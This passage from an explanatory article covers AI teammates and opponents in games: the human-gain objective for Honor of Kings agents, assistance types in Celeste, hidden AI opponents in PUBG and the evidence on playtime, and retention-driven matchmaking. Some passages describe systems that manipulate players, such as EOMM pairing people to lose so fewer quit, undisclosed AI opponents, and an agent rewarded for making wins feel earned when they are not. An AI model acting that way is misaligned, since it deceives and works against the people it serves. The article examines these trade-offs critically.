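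They first had Wukong play with a simulated human and trained a network to predict V(s), the points the player would go on to earn from situation s. The baseline is therefore what players achieve with teammates who have not learned to help them, rather than what they achieve alone. They then trained the agent further. If the player earns G points after the agent takes action a, the gain is

Δ(s, a) = G − V(s).

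A second network estimates D(s), the average of the positive gains in that situation. Training makes an action more likely if the following score is positive and less likely if it is negative:

A(s, a) + α × [Δ(s, a) − D(s)].

A(s, a) measures how much better action a is for the agent's original reward, which includes winning, than the agent's usual choice. The researchers set α, the weight on the player's goals, to 2.

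Suppose a player is heading for a monster and would earn 6 more points on average beside Wukong. The agent has three equally likely actions. Two of them produce gains, of 3 and 1, so D is 2.

| Agent's action | Player's points | Gain | Gain − D | A | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protect the player | 9 | 3 | 1 | −0.5 | 1.5 |
| Leave the monster to the player | 7 | 1 | −1 | 0 | −2 |
| Take the monster | 5 | −1 | −3 | 0.5 | −5.5 |

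Protecting the player becomes more likely, although it slightly reduces the agent's own reward.

Gao and colleagues compared this human-gain agent with one trained directly on the player's points. In 10,000 simulated games each, both helped the simulated player achieve the four goals. But the agent trained on points followed the player around for the entire game, and its win rate dropped sharply, while the human-gain agent's win rate fell only slightly.

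The baseline does not fully explain this difference, because the direct version also subtracts one, the player's average with the current agent. That average is 7 in the example, which gives the three actions 2, 0 and −2, each 1 higher than in the "Gain − D" column. Adding the same number to every action in a situation does not change the average direction of training, so with unlimited data and exact estimates, both methods would teach the same behavior. The human-gain agent's advantage must come from something practical, such as noise in limited data or errors in the networks' estimates, but the experiments do not isolate the cause.

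### Tests with real players

The same 30 people, half from the top 1% of players and half from the top 30%, then played 20 matches each. Their four teammates were either all Wukong agents or all human-gain agents, and nobody told them which.

| | Top 1%, with Wukong | Top 1%, with human gain | Top 30%, with Wukong | Top 30%, with human gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matches won | 52% | 46.7% | 34% | 30% |
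| MVP score | 8.86 | 10.28 | 7.44 | 9.10 |
| Highlights | 0.53 | 0.87 | 0.37 | 0.75 |
| Participation | 46% | 58% | 41% | 59% |
| Resources | 5.30 | 6.28 | 4.98 | 5.80 |
| Rating of the experience (1 to 5) | 3.06 | 4.22 | 2.40 | 4.01 |

Players won less often with the human-gain agent but enjoyed the matches much more. If the matches were split evenly, each agent played about 300, and chance could explain the drop in win rate. But the win rate also fell in the simulations, and it fell further when the researchers increased α, so the trade-off is probably real. The players' preference for the human-gain agent is more convincing because they received $2 for winning on top of $5 per match.

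The ratings may still be biased in the agent's favor. The instructions told participants that their teammates would help them achieve their individual goals, so participants may have looked for this help and rated the agent more highly for it. The study also did not compare the agent with human teammates.

Players who care more about winning might want a different balance. Gao and colleagues added a setting under which the agent helps with personal goals only when its estimate of the team's prospects is above a chosen threshold. Raising the threshold increased the win rate but reduced this help. They leave teams with several people to future work. On such a team, two players may want the same monster, and the agent would have to decide whose gain counts.

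### Help with planning and help with execution

In Honor of Kings, a kill counts toward the player's goals only if the player's own character makes it. Rewarding gains is riskier when the agent can achieve the goal on the player's behalf. Suppose a player finishes a difficult level in 20% of attempts, and an agent that takes over the controls always finishes it. If the goal is to finish levels, taking over produces the largest possible gain, 80 percentage points, even though the player only watches.

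Aytemiz, Shu and colleagues (2020), in *Your Buddy, the Grandmaster*, offer a way to think about how much an agent should do. They use the example of Celeste, a game in which the player jumps, dashes and climbs through obstacles. The player has to find a route (planning) and press the right buttons at the right time (execution), and an agent can help with either:

| Kind of help | Who plans the route | Who carries it out |
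|---|---|---|
| Ghost | AI | Player |
| Click to Move | Player | AI |
| One Button Celeste | AI | AI, except that the player controls the jumps |
| Playing the whole game | AI | AI |

The first two, Ghost and Click to Move, were built in a simplified copy of Celeste. With Ghost, the player presses a key, and a search program finds a route from the character's current position to the goal. A gray copy of the character then demonstrates the route, and the player must repeat it. With Click to Move, the player clicks on a nearby spot, and the program works out the moves to get there.

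Celeste's designers meant both working out the route and making the jumps to be challenging, so an agent that finishes the level for the player removes both challenges. Helping with one can preserve the other. Someone who cannot press buttons quickly may still enjoy working out the route and could use Click to Move for the jumps. The same help would ruin the game for someone who enjoys difficult jumps. Counting finished levels does not distinguish these players, so the objective also has to include which challenge the player wants to keep.

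Click to Move made play halting, because the character sometimes reached a spot in midair and fell before the player could click again. Aytemiz and colleagues did not test either kind of help with players. They cite earlier research by Andersen and colleagues, who found that a help button can make people less engaged with some games.

### Easier opponents and more playing time

Game companies often judge a feature by how much people play. In 2020, AI opponents began appearing in some matches of PUBG: Battlegrounds, the game in which Krafton later tested its talking teammate. They were slightly weaker than average players and were meant to keep beginners from giving up. Players knew that some opponents were AI but could not tell which ones during a match.

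The University of Florida's *Video game AI opponents boost play time, gaming with friends* (2026), a news release from July, reports that people spent about 50% more time in the game after this change and that team play rose by about 28%. George Mason University's *Fake it until they make it* (2026) gives more detailed figures:

| | All play | Play with friends |
|---|---|---|
| Time | +49.3% | +27.7% |
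| Number of matches | +16.7% | +8.8% |

The figures come from *Interlopers or Catalysts?*, a study by Zhechao Yang, Qili Wang and Liangfei Qiu. They analyzed records of 3,798 players from December 2019 to August 2020 and compared two groups. Players in one group played only matches with AI opponents after their first such match, while those in the other played only against people.

The researchers used difference-in-differences, which compares how much each group changed. If the first group went from 10 minutes a week to 16 and the second from 10 to 12, the estimated effect would be 4 minutes. This removes the effect of anything that influenced both groups equally, such as a popular update.

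The percentages are less reliable than they look. According to the *Online Appendices for “Interlopers or Catalysts?”*, matches also became about 21% shorter. With 16.7% more matches, people would then have spent about 8% less time playing, not 49% more. The conflict probably arises because the researchers used a logarithmic scale, which can give misleading percentages when players have many weeks without play. The appendices discuss this problem and report a 78% increase in matches using another method. Without logarithms, the estimated effect is about a quarter of a match and 2.5 minutes per week.

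Nobody assigned players to the groups at random, and this creates several possible confounders, meaning other differences that could explain the result:

- **Active players meet more AI opponents.** Someone whose friends invite them back to the game will play more and is also more likely to enter a match with AI opponents. Past play did not consistently predict who would enter such matches or when, but it would not reveal a new invitation.
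- **The first week counts in the method's favor.** Players join the first group in a week when they play, while people in the other group may not play at all that week. The estimated effect on the share of matches played with friends was about 34 percentage points in the first week but only 8 to 11 points in the next eight.
- **The pandemic began during the study.** Lockdowns may have affected the groups differently. When the researchers replaced their week-by-week adjustment with the number of US COVID cases, the estimated effect on playing time fell by about 40% but remained positive.

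The researchers also calculated that a hidden difference would have to raise the odds of entering matches with AI opponents by 80% before the effect on playing time might no longer be statistically significant. The study is reasonable evidence that the AI opponents increased play, but weak evidence that they increased it by half.

Yang and colleagues think victories made players more confident and more willing to join friends. They measured confidence by players' distance from the opponents they eliminated, but weaker opponents may be easier to hit from far away. Their explanation has some direct support from interviews with ten players, several of whom said that easier matches helped them build confidence or relax.

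This explanation depends partly on players not knowing whom they have beaten. Yang told George Mason University that a victory may feel less valuable if the opponent is obviously artificial. In *Game AI Not Fun?*, Ito (2026) reviewed 20 studies that compared human and computer opponents. Pooled results from nine of them showed that people enjoyed playing against computers about 0.63 standard deviations less than playing against humans. In ten of the 20 studies, participants who thought they had a human opponent were playing a computer, so the belief alone can affect enjoyment. Labeling PUBG's AI opponents would be more honest but might make the game less enjoyable.

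### When the measures disagree

More playing time does not always mean a better game. A hint that gets a stuck player through a level in ten minutes instead of an hour may reduce playing time and increase enjoyment. When designers optimize engagement directly, players can end up spending more time on a game they enjoy less.

*EOMM* (2017) describes a matchmaking system that predicts each player's risk of leaving the game for a period such as a week, then chooses the pairings with the lowest total risk. Suppose four players can have either two fair matches or two uneven ones. After the fair matches, each player has a 25% chance of leaving. After the uneven matches, the two likely winners each have a 10% chance of leaving and the two likely losers each have a 35% chance. The system chooses the uneven matches because the expected number of players leaving is 0.9 instead of 1, even though this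 sets two players up to lose.

Engagement can also rise while players receive less. *FAST-Q* (2025) tested a learned policy for choosing what to show people when they log in to RummyCircle, an online card game platform. In a 21-day experiment, people spent more time on the platform while the cost of their rewards fell. This is good for the company but does not show that players were better off.

How much people enjoy a game can also differ from how well they do, as in the Hanabi study, where people preferred the partner that scored no better. *Understanding Role Switching in Human-AI Collaboration through Multimodal Behavioral Signals* (2025) reports that people with an AI teammate won 13 of 21 games and lost four, yet their average satisfaction was 2.72, below the neutral rating of 3. Even the winners rated their team's cohesion at only 2.82.

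Researchers have optimized some of these measures directly but used others only to evaluate a finished system:

| Measure | Optimized directly | Only measured afterward |
|---|---|---|
| Personal goals in a match | Human-gain agent | – |
| Time played or risk of leaving | EOMM | PUBG's AI opponents |
| Reported enjoyment | None of these systems | Human-gain agent, F.A.C.U.L. |

The last system in the table is an AI companion that follows spoken or written instructions in a shooting game. In *F.A.C.U.L* (2025), 24 players compared it with random human teammates, a menu of commands and playing alone. Players most often chose the companion and the human teammates for enjoyment, but the companion's training objective did not include the players' answers.

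Gao and colleagues suggest combining human gain with rewards learned from people's feedback. This could capture goals that are hard to quantify, but a single rating after a match of 10 to 20 minutes gives little information about which actions helped. Learning from this feedback would also reward the agent for making victories feel earned, even when they are not.
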